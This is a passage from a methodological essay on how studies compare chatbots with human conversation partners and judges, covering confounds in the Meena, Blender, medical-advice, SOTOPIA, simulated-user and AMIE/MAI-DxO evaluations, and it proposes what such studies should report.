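Meena's partners were paid workers who knew they were talking to a chatbot and scored it themselves. Meena's score and the human score therefore differ in who talked, what they knew, who did the scoring, and how many people scored each turn.

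The number of scorers matters more than it might seem. Suppose any one worker has an 80% chance of accepting a certain reply. If one worker decides, the reply gets credit 80% of the time. If five workers vote independently, the chance that at least three accept it is:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.94

Meena's replies were each judged by one worker, while human replies were judged by a majority vote of five. If each worker independently had an 80% chance of accepting a reply, a majority of five would accept it about 94% of the time. That 14-point gain comes from the voting rule alone and is twice the gap between Meena's 79% and the human 86%. The 80% is hypothetical, and the effect would be smaller for replies that nearly everyone accepts. But workers did often disagree. On a fixed set of prompts, their agreement was 76% about whether a reply made sense and 66% about whether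 it was specific.

The table lists the main confounds and which side each could help.

| Difference between the conditions | Possible effect | Helps |
|---|---|---|
| Meena's partners knew it was a chatbot | They sometimes said unusual things to test its limits, which are harder to answer sensibly | People |
| The volunteers worked for the same company | Common ground makes it easier to be specific, but outside raters may miss a reference | Either |
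| The volunteers had several chats each and little at stake | They may have run out of interest and given vague replies | Meena |
| Meena's partners scored it themselves | They may have noticed nonsense that an outside reader would overlook | People |
| Meena's scorers knew the replies came from a machine | They may have marked them down for that | People |
| Five votes decided each human turn | Voting raises the score of replies that most raters accept | People |

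Most of these confounds work against Meena, so the seven-point gap may exaggerate how far it was from the volunteers. But nobody measured the sizes of the confounds, so they can't be subtracted from the gap. The comparison between people and Mitsuku, an older chatbot, was fairer because company volunteers chatted with Mitsuku and outside workers scored it by majority vote. Mitsuku scored 30 points lower than people did.

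The human score also changed with the task. When paid workers replied to fixed prompts instead of chatting, people scored 82%.

Blender's 49% came from a comparison with the same human conversations. Readers judged both sides in the same way, which removed the differences in scoring, but Blender had talked to paid workers while the volunteers had talked to each other. The near tie overstates Blender's ability if the volunteers were bored, and understates it if the paid workers gave Blender odd or curt messages to answer. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) points out that reusing old conversations saves money and lets separate studies share a baseline. However, any peculiarity of those 21 volunteers affects every later comparison.

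### How people write to a chatbot

A 2015 study by Hill, Ford and Farreras found a lot of swearing in people's messages to a chatbot. Adiwardana and colleagues cite it as evidence that people behave differently with chatbots. In *A Case Study of User Communication Styles*, Hewitt and Beaver (2020) object that the study's human and chatbot conversations came from unrelated settings, so either the setting or the partner could explain the difference.

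Hewitt and Beaver instead studied customers of one financial company, who used its website chat for the same purposes whether a person or a chatbot answered. The company told customers when they were talking to the chatbot. The sample had 16,794 conversations with human agents and 27,674 with the chatbot, 8,324 of which ended with a transfer to a human agent. The table shows averages per customer turn.

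| | Words | Expressions of thanks | Uses of "you" and similar words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who talked only to a human agent | 14.3 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Customers who talked only to the chatbot | 9.1 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Transferred customers, while with the chatbot | 8.1 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Transferred customers, after reaching a person | 12.5 | 0.11 | 0.30 |

Customers transferred from the chatbot to a human agent are the best evidence that the partner affects how people write, because the same people wrote longer and more personal messages as soon as they reached the agent. But the chatbot had already failed to solve their problem by then, which may also have changed how they wrote. People almost never swore at the chatbot, perhaps because they were dealing with their bank cards rather than chatting for fun.

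People still write differently to newer chatbots than to human agents. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, used a language model to score customers' messages to human agents and to chatbots based on language models. The messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness and 5.3% higher for grammar, but the two groups did not differ significantly in clarity or informativeness. The grammar result seems at odds with Hewitt and Beaver's finding that customers misspelled 4.2% of words when writing to human agents and only 2.0% when writing to the chatbot. Customers may have typed more carefully to the older chatbot because it could not cope with mistakes, and less carefully to newer ones that could.

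Some of the difference comes from what people believe about their partner. Zhang and Yu describe an earlier study of customer services that combined chatbots with human agents. Users who knew a person was involved wrote longer messages and more complex sentences, mainly because they cared about the impression they made.

If interrogators know which partner is the machine, they may send the human partner fuller and friendlier messages to answer. Testers can avoid this by hiding the partners' identities, as Jones and Bergen did, although an interrogator who becomes suspicious halfway through may still start writing differently.

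### Doctors who wrote 52 words

The human partner's effort can matter as much as their identity. *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) used 195 medical questions from AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer and moderators check the credentials of those who say they are doctors. The study compared the doctor's answer to each question with one from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5.

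Three health professionals judged each pair of replies, one from ChatGPT and one from a doctor, without being told who had written which. They preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. On five-point scales, ChatGPT's replies averaged 4.13 for quality and 3.65 for empathy, compared with 3.26 and 2.15 for the doctors' replies.

The doctors' replies averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's 211. When Ayers and colleagues looked only at the doctors' longer replies, ChatGPT's share fell to 71.4% against the longer half and 62.0% against the longest quarter. This suggests that effort explains part of the result, although doctors may also have written more when they knew more about the subject. The analysis could not show what would happen at equal length, because the longest quarter began at only 62 words.

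Ayers and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The judges were coauthors of the paper, which could have biased them, and they did not separately check the answers for accuracy. No patients took part. A doctor treating a patient in a clinic would also know more about the patient than one answering a forum post.

Hiding the author may not have worked either. Ayers and colleagues removed giveaways such as "I'm an artificial intelligence", but style alone can reveal that a reply is AI-written. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice about medicines, evaluators at three levels of expertise recognised ChatGPT's replies as AI-written in 209 of 210 judgments. Doctors outperformed ChatGPT in that study, even though ChatGPT's replies were again much longer (a median of 186 words against 77), so longer replies do not always do better. It is hard to say what reversed the result,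 because the two studies used different questions, doctors and judges.

Newer models have also done well against volunteers on Reddit. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* reports that over 90% of the ratings for Gemini 2.5 Pro were favourable in nine of ten areas, while at least 45% of the ratings for replies from Reddit users tagged as doctors were unfavourable in nine of ten. The models have improved since 2022, but this study still compares them with people answering strangers on a forum.

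That is the right baseline for somebody whose only alternative is to post on Reddit, but the comparison is much weaker evidence of whether ChatGPT communicates better than a doctor who has time to answer properly.

### What an AI label does to a rating

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, used 65 of the same questions to separate the effect of a reply from the effect of its label. Participants imagined they were the patient and read one reply, written by either ChatGPT or a doctor. They were told, truthfully or not, that a chatbot or a doctor had written it. The table shows their average empathy ratings on a five-point scale.

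| Actual author | Told a doctor wrote it | Told a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Doctor | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Labelling a reply as a chatbot's lowered its rating by about 0.3 points, whoever wrote it. ChatGPT's replies scored about one point higher than the human replies when both had the same label. With truthful labels, the difference was 0.72 points (3.30 versus 2.58). The label therefore removed over a quarter of ChatGPT's advantage, and it could have decided the result if the scores had been closer. Ratings of quality, trust and liking followed the same pattern.

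Exclusions weaken Ruben and colleagues' estimate of the label's effect. They kept only 1,454 of 2,484 recruits, partly because they excluded participants who did not correctly remember who had supposedly written the reply. The groups told that a chatbot wrote the reply ended up about half as large as those told that a doctor did. If people who doubted the chatbot label were more likely to be excluded, the remaining groups may not have been fully comparable.

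The replies themselves mattered more than the label. Student coders who did not know the study involved AI rated the doctors' replies as much more hurried than ChatGPT's (2.42 versus 1.11 on a three-point scale). They also found less reassurance and less validation of the patient's feelings in the doctors' replies.

### Listeners people had chosen

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, tested whether judges' verdicts depend on whether they wanted to talk to an AI system. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI system or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other and told them which it was.

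The conversations were five-minute text chats. Human listeners and the AI system received the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic. The AI system was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. After exclusions, the two experiments included 944 people who had shared an experience, about 65% of whom had asked for the AI system.

The table shows how much higher people rated the AI system than the human listener. They rated enjoyment, satisfaction and the wish to continue on seven-point scales.

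| Rating | People who had chosen AI | People who had chosen a person |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.72 higher | No significant difference |
| Enjoyment | 1.09 higher | No significant difference |
| Wish to continue | 1.15 higher | No significant difference |
| Satisfaction | 1.22 higher | 0.52 higher |

For three of the four ratings, the AI system was rated significantly better only among people who had wanted it. Satisfaction does not fit the paper's title, because even people who had asked for a human listener were more satisfied with the AI system. For all four ratings, the effect of the partner differed significantly between people who had wanted the AI system and people who had wanted a human, so the contrast does not rest only on one group's result being significant and the other's not.

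The AI system did not seem to treat the two groups differently. When Shi and colleagues had a language model rate the empathy in the system's messages, the scores were practically the same whether or not people had chosen the system. The difference apparently came from how people received the messages.

The overall result of such a test therefore depends on how many judges wanted an AI system in the first place:

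Average advantage = (share who chose AI × their advantage) + (share who chose a person × their advantage)

With the 65% in these experiments, the AI system's average advantage in satisfaction is:

0.65 × 1.22 + 0.35 × 0.52 = 0.98

If only 25% had chosen it, the average would be:

0.25 × 1.22 + 0.75 × 0.52 = 0.70

A share of 25% is realistic for some questions. At the start of a separate month-long study by Shi and colleagues, 25.4% of participants said they would choose a chatbot as a partner for personal issues. The question did not limit the human alternative to a stranger, so participants could have been thinking of a friend or a therapist.

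The human listeners were other online participants with no particular training, and they wrote about 15 words a turn, while the AI system wrote 57. People sharing an experience also wrote more to the AI system than to a person (29 words a turn compared with 21), possibly because they were matching the length of its messages. In customer service, Hewitt and Beaver found that people wrote less to a machine than to a person.

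The assignment was also not perfectly random, because anyone who waited more than three minutes for a human partner was switched to the AI system before learning of the assignment. Shi and colleagues also excluded conversations in which either side sent fewer than three messages, which happened more often with human partners. This probably helped the human listeners, but including everyone who had talked to their assigned partner did not substantially change the results.

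Judges' preferences can also change with experience. After the five-minute conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI system said they would choose an AI system next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. In the month-long study, 981 people used ChatGPT daily. The share who would choose a chatbot for personal issues rose by 11.6 percentage points among those assigned personal topics, but fell by 1.2 points among those assigned impersonal ones. Two groups of judges could therefore disagree about the same chatbot because one group has confided in chatbots more often.

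### Taking part and reading transcripts

Judges who read a conversation may also notice different things from people who take part in it. Smith and colleagues asked paid workers to compare chatbots with one another in several ways. In one comparison, both chatbots were the same size, but only one had extra training on conversations. The other had learned only from Reddit posts, and its replies generally made less sense in context. The table shows how often the chatbot with the extra training won.

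| How people judged the chatbots | Preference | Humanness |
|---|---|---|
| Chose between replies from both during a chat | 93% | 93% |
| Rated each reply from one chatbot during a chat | 64% | 62% |
| Rated one chatbot at the end of a chat | 71% | 73% |
| Read two finished conversations by other people | 70% | 54% |

Participants who saw both replies during a chat found the better chatbot more human in 93% of conversations, while readers were split almost evenly. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because the 93% counts conversations in which the better chatbot won more turns, leaving out the first reply. The better chatbot won 84% of individual turns, which is still 30 points above the readers' figure. Smith and colleagues suggest that a senseless reply is obvious to someone in the conversation but easier for a reader to miss.

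Participants who saw only one chatbot at a time were much less decisive, so taking part was not enough by itself to produce clear judgments. Readers can easily see a pattern that runs through a whole conversation, and on such patterns they did about as well as participants. When two chatbots differed only in whether they had a minimum reply length, readers judged the one with longer replies more human in 77% of comparisons, and participants choosing between replies did so in 79% of conversations.

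This casts further doubt on Blender's near tie with people, since readers of its conversations could have missed senseless replies that would have bothered a participant. But Smith and colleagues did not include human partners, so their results cannot show how large the difference would have been.

Different groups of judges can also produce different scores. Smith and colleagues cite earlier work in which experts and paid online workers agreed about which chatbot was better but gave it very different win rates. In their own study, ratings of individual chatbots depended heavily on the day, perhaps because different workers were available, so they tested all four chatbots at the same time. A study that compares chatbots with human partners needs to test the humans at that time too.

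### What a study should report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, but its requirements for human baselines apply just as well to tests of conversation. Developers must state how many people took part, how they were recruited and what qualifications they had. They must also report the human results, the testing conditions and any differences between the human and AI tests. If they have no human baseline, they must explain why and offer another point of reference.

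A conversation study needs some further details, because the partner and the judge can both change the score. It should report at least:

- how many people supplied the human conversations, how many conversations each had, and how they were recruited and paid;
- what relevant skills they had, how much time they were given and what they could look up;
- what participants and judges knew about who was human, and whether judges could guess when nobody told them;
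- whether judges took part or read transcripts, and how many judgments decided each score;
- whether judges wanted to talk to a person or an AI system beforehand, and how much experience they had with chatbots;
- when the human and chatbot conversations took place, how long the replies were, and any other differences between the two conditions.

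## Tests that give both partners a specific situation

A study can describe its human partners and judges in full and still measure only small talk. Another approach keeps the conversation partner but tells both sides what the conversation is for. Skantze and Doğruöz call this scenario-based evaluation and suggest giving both the chatbot and the user a detailed description of the setting. In their own trial with Blender, however, only the tester knew the purpose of each conversation. The tester also opened the conversations differently, mentioning the 1,000 dollars to Blender straight away, but to the person only after saying that there was a decision to make and waiting for a reply.

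### Deciding how to spend 1,000 euros

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a chatbot is as good as a person at making a decision with someone. Each participant will have two conversations, one with a person and one with the chatbot, in random order. Each of the developer's seven choices can remove a confound, but doing so has a drawback.

The speech event should match the chatbot's intended use. A joint decision about money suits an assistant for people who share a household, but would reveal little about one that teaches French. Fixing the event prevents large differences in topic. Without it, one partner might get questions about the weather and the other a request for advice on a divorce. However, the result applies only to that kind of event. The developer also needs several versions of the situation so that the score doesn't depend on the details of one.

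Both partners need the same briefing, as in Shi and colleagues' experiments. The person reads it on a screen and the chatbot gets the same text in its prompt, with a final line stating that the other partner has read it too. This makes the situation common ground and rules out unequal information as an explanation for the result. But because the chatbot starts with all the facts, the test cannot show whether it would have asked for them.

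Private roles can restore some of that uncertainty, as in this example:

| | First partner | Second partner |
|---|---|---|
| Both partners read | You share a flat and have received a refund of 1,000 euros. Agree on how to spend it. | The same |
| Only this partner reads | Your bicycle was stolen. A new one costs 400 euros. | You would like the two of you to go away for a weekend. It costs 700 euros. |

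Together, the two wishes cost 1,100 euros, so the partners have to find out what each other wants and give something up. If the chatbot and the human partners play each role equally often, neither benefits from having the easier wish. The drawback is that people have to argue for a bicycle they don't need.

Whether to reveal which partner is the chatbot depends on what the developer wants to know. Testing whether participants can identify the chatbot requires hiding its identity, which includes delaying its messages, as Jones and Bergen did. This also prevents an AI label from affecting the ratings or how participants write. However, the chatbot then has to pretend to be human, for example by claiming to own a bicycle, and the result may not apply to a product whose users know they are talking to a chatbot. If the developer wants to know which partner participants prefer, disclosure is closer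 to real use, but participants' feelings about AI will affect the score. Testing both with and without disclosure would separate the effect of those feelings from the effect of the conversation itself, but would need twice as many participants.

The two conversations should also end by the same rule, for example when the partners agree or after ten minutes. This prevents one partner from doing better just because it had more time. However, a short limit can hide faults that would appear later, and a minimum length would make people keep talking after they had reached agreement.

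The questions afterwards should be about the decision. Did your partner take your wishes into account? Did they stick to what you had already agreed? Would you make another decision with them? A charming partner who forgets the budget should score worse on these than on a general question about who was better company. Participants can also write down what they think the pair decided, which moves the test slightly closer to a trial with a real outcome. New questions need their own evidence of validity, and the scores cannot be compared directly with those from a different situation, such as breaking bad news.

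Finally, the developer should report each event separately, so that a strong result in one cannot hide a weak result in another. This is expensive. If each participant makes one choice between the two partners, the number needed for a margin of ten percentage points either side of 50% is:

0.25 × (1.96 / 0.10)² = 96

Sixteen speech events would need 16 × 96 = 1,536 participants. Most developers would probably learn more from testing three or four events properly.

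### Elephants, runaway trains and the Turing Hotel

The Personal Imitation Game (November 2026) takes several of these steps. Wellyanto and colleagues put three people who know each other in one chat room. One of them, the interrogator, must work out which of the other two is a particular friend (the target) and which is an impersonator. The three spend up to ten minutes planning something together, such as getting a baby elephant down from the roof of a skyscraper, stopping a runaway train or defusing a bomb in a museum. The task gives them something to discuss and rules out questions that would end the game at once, such as what someone gave the interrogator for their birthday. In the all-human games, the interrogator and the target earned $5 each if the guess was correct, and the impersonator earned $10 if it was wrong.

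Wellyanto and colleagues arrived at this design through two pilot studies. In the first, 29 people planned a break-in at Area 51, a secretive American military base, while hiding their own identities and guessing everyone else's. The sessions took 60 to 90 minutes, participants found it tiring to do everything at once, and not everyone could relate to the scenario. The second pilot gave 30 people separate roles and the three simpler emergencies. Wellyanto and colleagues concluded that planning tasks in settings everyone understands produced the richest discussions. But because every task they describe involves planning, the pilots are much better evidence of which plans people enjoy discussing than of whether planning produces richer talk than an open conversation.

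The main results come from small samples:

| Target | Impersonator | Interrogator chose the target | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Another person | 17 of 30 games | 39% to 73% |
| AI system imitating one of the authors | A friend of the author | 7 of 10 games | 40% to 89% |
| The author | The AI system | 13 of 20 games | 43% to 82% |

None of these rates differs significantly from 50%. The drop in the AI system's success, from 70% when it played the target to 35% against the real author, is also hard to interpret. The system always played the target in the first round and the impersonator in the third, so participants had already read its messages before they met the author. Each topic was also assigned to a fixed round, and in the third round the author answered two chats at once while each copy of the system answered one.

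The participants' comments are more informative about the value of a task. One thought their partner was trying to sound like the author "instead of participating in the actual story". Another said the author would have been "more proactive", and a third became suspicious when an insult got no response. It is easier to notice that a partner is contributing nothing when the two have a task, such as rescuing an elephant. The prompt may have caused some of this passivity, since it told the system to stay on topic, which could have discouraged it from arguing.

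*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (March 2026) describes a test that gave everyone the same conditions but no purpose. Four anonymous participants, a mix of people and language models, chatted for three minutes, and then each named those they thought were human. The platform sent everyone the same messages and asked them the same question. The conversations had no set topic, and the researchers kept them short partly because they thought longer ones would be hard to sustain without one. For future tests, they suggest themed rooms for people with particular interests.

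The platform treated both partners equally, but the models wrote much more. People wrote 5.3 words per message on average, while the models wrote more than three times as many and sent about 3.5 times as many messages. The briefings also differed slightly, because each model had an additional prompt that gave it a personality. Message length alone probably doesn't explain the verdicts, since people were about equally accurate with models whose messages differed a lot in length. Testers who give both partners the same situation still need to check how much each one wrote.

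### SOTOPIA and private goals

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2023) combined shared situations with private goals on a larger scale, using 90 scenarios. In one, both players know that an antique chair is for sale for $100. The buyer's goal is to pay $80 and the seller's is to get $90, but neither knows the other's goal. The players also take on characters with jobs, personalities and secrets. Friends can see most of each other's profile and strangers none of it, so the relationship determines how much common ground they start with. After at most 20 turns, each player gets seven scores, including ones for how close they came to their goal, how believable they were and how they affected the relationship.

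To compare GPT-4, then a leading model, with people, Zhou and colleagues used the 20 tasks that were hardest for the model. They collected 40 conversations between a person and GPT-4 and 20 between two people, without telling participants whether their partner was a person or GPT-4. The last row of the table is the plain average of all seven scores.

| Score | GPT-4, talking to a person | Person, talking to GPT-4 | Person, talking to a person |
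|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal (0 to 10) | 4.85 | 5.95 | 6.15 |
| Believability (0 to 10) | 9.25 | 9.15 | 9.10 |
| Average of all seven scores | 2.59 | 2.68 | 2.72 |

People were significantly better than GPT-4 at reaching their goals, although GPT-4 seemed just as believable. When GPT-4 was a buyer with a target price of $454, it sometimes opened by offering exactly $454, so further bargaining could only raise the price. A person in the same position started at $400. A judge asked only which buyer sounded human could easily have missed this difference.

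The tie on believability is less certain than the difference in goals. GPT-4 gave all of these scores, and human raters saw similar trends overall. But when people were playing, GPT-4's scores correlated strongly with human raters' scores for goals (0.78) and only weakly for believability (0.27). GPT-4 also wrote 45.5 words a turn, compared with 16.8 for people, so length could have affected the judgments.

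GPT-4 is long out of date, but researchers still use the test. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) calls it the most authoritative benchmark of social intelligence and focuses on the goal score and the average of all seven scores. The average is a poor summary because, in the comparison above, it shrinks a gap of more than a point in the goal score to about a tenth of a point.

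### Continuing a human conversation

In a role-play, the two conversations soon go different ways. If the chatbot's partner writes curt messages and the other person's partner writes friendly ones, judges are comparing more than two speakers. *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?* suggests a solution for future studies:

1. Record a conversation between two people.
2. Cut it at a chosen turn.
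3. Give the chatbot everything up to that point and have it write the next reply.
4. Ask judges to compare this reply with the one the person actually gave.

In the conversation about the 1,000 euros, for example, the tester objects in their fourth message that the sum is small for a long-term investment. A chatbot would read the seven turns ending with this objection and write the eighth. Judges would then compare its reply with that of the human partner, who said that it depends on the investment.

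The chatbot and the human reply to the same conversation history, so neither has had an easier partner. The tester cannot treat the chatbot differently, because they finished writing before it joined in. Slow replies don't matter, and researchers can reuse the recorded conversations to test every new model.

What the design misses is how a chatbot copes with its own mistakes. Suppose it has a 5% chance of derailing the conversation with any one reply. It would look nearly perfect in a test of single replies. But the human conversations in that study averaged about 18 turns, or nine replies from each partner, and the chance of getting through nine replies without a derailment is:

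0.95⁹ = 0.63

More than a third of the chatbot's conversations would go wrong. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but one confused reply probably makes the next more likely.

The result also depends on which turns are tested. When the tester explained how to make lentil soup, the person's replies included "Ok", "Noted!" and "Got it!", which almost any chatbot could match. A tester who looks for more demanding turns may pick those that suit a particular result, so it is safer to set a rule for choosing them in advance. The chatbot also has to continue a plan that somebody else began, while the person knows what they had in mind, an advantage they would not have if the chatbot were in its own conversation.

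### When a language model plays the user

Human partners are slow and expensive, so many developers use simulated users instead. Simulated users can follow a detailed briefing thousands of times, but they may not follow it as a person would.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared people with simulators using τ-bench, in which AI agents deal with the customers of an airline and a shop. They had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customers in the same 165 tasks, with the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models, in up to 77.8% of the tasks.

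The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. Of the turns written by people, 29.0% were short and 15.3% were polite, compared with 1.0% and 49.0% of GPT-4o's. A simulator might open with a name, an email address and an order number, while a person would just ask for help with a return. Simulators also complained less when something went wrong. They were even worse as judges of human-likeness, with GPT-5.1 rating the agent higher than people did by 55% of the scale.

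*Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that tests with simulated users overestimate an agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimate it on the hardest. A developer therefore cannot correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount. Simulated users also imitate some demographic groups and dialects better than others, according to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of this research.

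Better instructions may not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's prompt based on their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index. Another option is to train a model on messages from real users. The survey describes work in which assistants performed much worse with such models, and takes this as a sign that cooperative simulators had been hiding weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues also found low success rates with models trained to imitate users, but they attribute this to the models' poor understanding of their instructions. One such model sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. A simulator that lowers assistants' scores is therefore not necessarily more realistic.

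The best evidence for simulators comes from SimulatorArena, a study cited in *MirrorBench* (2026), in which simulated users ranked AI assistants in much the same order as people did for maths tutoring and writing documents. If that holds for other tasks, simulators could show which of two chatbots is better even when they exaggerate how good both are. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking stays the same. This is sensible for comparing chatbots with each other, but comparing a chatbot with a human partner depends on the actual level of performance, so it still requires people rather than simulated users.

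### The objection that role-play is thin

Skantze and Doğruöz acknowledge that their proposal would require paid workers to act out the scenarios, probably without much interest in them, and that no briefing can tell the workers everything that two people with a real decision to make would know.

Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, makes a stronger version of this objection. Someone told to book a flight will never decide not to bother. The instructions provide both the goal and the willingness to pursue it, so the test cannot show how a chatbot deals with a person who is losing interest. By this argument, even Zhou and colleagues' 451 people are an imperfect standard, because they were also playing customers.

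Chen studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a verified payment. Chen adapted the continuation design by replacing the customer instead of the chatbot. A simulator read a real conversation until 30%, 60% or 90% of the customer's turns had passed, then wrote the customer's next message. A language model then rated the real and simulated messages, each on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

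The simulated messages were 0.09 points closer to buying than the real ones for customers who later paid, and 0.40 points closer for those who never paid. Real non-buyers expressed resistance in 25.1% of these messages, compared with 13.5% for simulated non-buyers. Telling the simulator that it could be bored or impatient cut its average error to about a fifth of its original size, but mainly by making the eventual buyers too reluctant. The gap between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed.

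This is good evidence that language models are poor at imitating people who are about to walk away, but no human role-players took part, so it does not show that they have the same fault. The objection is still plausible for tasks where a refusal matters, such as persuading someone or asking a favour. It is weaker for giving instructions, because a person can follow a soup recipe properly even if they don't want the soup.

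Open conversations are artificial too, since a worker paid to chat with a stranger is also acting, only with vaguer instructions. A tester can also make the stakes real. The developer in the example could pick one pair at random and pay for whatever they agreed, so that every participant has a reason to care about the 1,000 euros. Skantze and Doğruöz suggest games and simulated worlds, where the setting gives players a reason to talk. This works well for negotiation, but few games involve comforting a friend. The most convincing solution is to recruit people who already have the decision to make, though the tester then has much less control over what they bring to it.

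Thin role-play probably affects the two partners unequally, which can bias the comparison. A person handling their fifth invented refund request may get bored and stop trying, while boredom doesn't affect a chatbot's replies. If so, thinner scenarios will make the chatbot look better relative to the person.

### Who chooses the situations

A tester can determine which partner does better by choosing the situations. The human comparison in *SOTOPIA* used tasks selected because they were difficult for GPT-4, so it could not show how GPT-4 compared with people on ordinary tasks. GPT-4 also wrote the scenarios, which the researchers checked and corrected, discarding 10%. A company could favor its chatbot by picking the situations it handles best or by training it on the published ones.

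Open conversations don't avoid this problem, because they favour chatbots that are good at small talk. With scenarios, at least everyone can see the tester's choice and criticise it. Testers can make that choice more defensible by fixing the list of scenarios before they see any results, basing it on records of what people use the chatbot for, and keeping some versions of each scenario secret until the test. The partners can still say what they like within each scenario, so a chatbot cannot get far with prepared replies.

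Any list of situations will leave some out. Doğruöz and Skantze omitted speech events such as catching up, because their participants had never met. A briefing could give two strangers an invented past, but only a paragraph of it to talk about. Testing how well a chatbot catches up with someone requires a person who has talked to it before.

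## Tests that measure what the conversation achieves

A conversation can go smoothly and still fail to achieve its purpose. A patient may find a chatbot clear and sympathetic, then stay at home with a condition that needs an ambulance. Some researchers therefore ignore how human a chatbot sounds and check whether the conversation achieved its goal, such as finding the right diagnosis or teaching a student to solve an equation. Medicine suits this approach because doctors can often establish afterwards what was wrong with a patient.

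### Three things to compare a chatbot with

If people using a chatbot make the right decision half the time, the chatbot could be excellent or useless, depending on how often they would have decided correctly without it. Testers use three kinds of comparison, each to answer a different question.

| Comparator | Question it answers | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A human professional | Could the chatbot do this part of the professional's job? | The test may stop the professional from working normally |
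| The person's usual resources, such as a search engine | Would people do better with the chatbot than with what they use now? | Usual resources vary between people and change over time |
| No help | Does the chatbot have any effect at all? | Almost any information or attention may help |

Suppose, using invented figures, that 40% of people choose the right level of medical care with no help, 50% after consulting a chatbot, 55% after using a search engine and 80% after seeing a doctor. The chatbot's developer could truthfully advertise that it helps people make better decisions, although most people would do better to keep using the search engine.

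The right comparator depends on who is deciding. A health service that wants to replace some consultations needs to compare the chatbot with doctors. Someone who wakes up at night with a bad headache can't see their doctor straight away, so the comparison with a search engine matters more. Comparing a chatbot with getting no help makes most sense for people who would otherwise wait months for a therapist, though even they can talk to friends and look things up.

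### AMIE and the doctors' working conditions

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews patients and suggests diagnoses and treatments. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), actors playing patients rated AMIE significantly better than primary care doctors on 24 of 26 scales, and specialists did so on 28 of 32. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) extended the comparison to three visits. AMIE's treatment recommendations scored 90% to 94% for preciseness, compared with 67% to 70% for the doctors', though a precise recommendation can still be wrong or too expensive.

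In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) point out that doctors in earlier simulations could only type, which is not how they normally see patients. They tested AMIE on 100 real patients with urgent appointments at a Boston clinic. Up to five days before the appointment, each patient described their problem to AMIE in a text chat while a doctor watched the screen, ready to step in. AMIE asked about the symptoms and gave the patient possible diagnoses to discuss at the clinic.

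Eight weeks after the appointments, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's suggestions worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. AMIE had listed that diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments (90%) and ranked it first for 55 (56%). Reviewers then compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the doctors who saw the patients. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but the doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

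AMIE's clear lead in the simulations disappeared once the doctors could work normally. The patients and the rating scales also changed, so working conditions may not fully explain the difference.

The tied opinions were also not independent, so some of the doctors' good diagnoses may have come from AMIE. The doctors could examine the patients and read their records, and they were given AMIE's conversation and its list of diagnoses. In 57% of the surveys from doctors who had read this material, the doctors thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did.

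The reviewers were not supposed to know which plan came from AMIE, but they could often tell. They guessed in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct (0.59 / 0.84). Every patient talked to AMIE, so without a second group who went straight to the doctor, nobody can tell whether the chat improved their care.

### MAI-DxO and a patient who always answers

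Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study, published in Science that October, of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. The system starts with a short description of a case, then asks questions and orders tests until it is ready to name a diagnosis. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), it correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Generalist doctors correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

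Giving the doctors their reference books cut MAI-DxO's lead on the hard cases from 61 points to 47, which is still very large. In an earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) told 21 doctors not to search online, partly because the doctors might have found the published cases.

The doctors also worked alone, on cases that a generalist would often refer to a specialist. Nori and colleagues ask whether such systems should be compared with individual doctors or with whole hospital teams. Either comparison can be right, depending on the setting. A remote clinic with one generalist and no specialist within reach would want to know how MAI-DxO compares with that generalist, while a large hospital would want to know whether it adds anything to the team.

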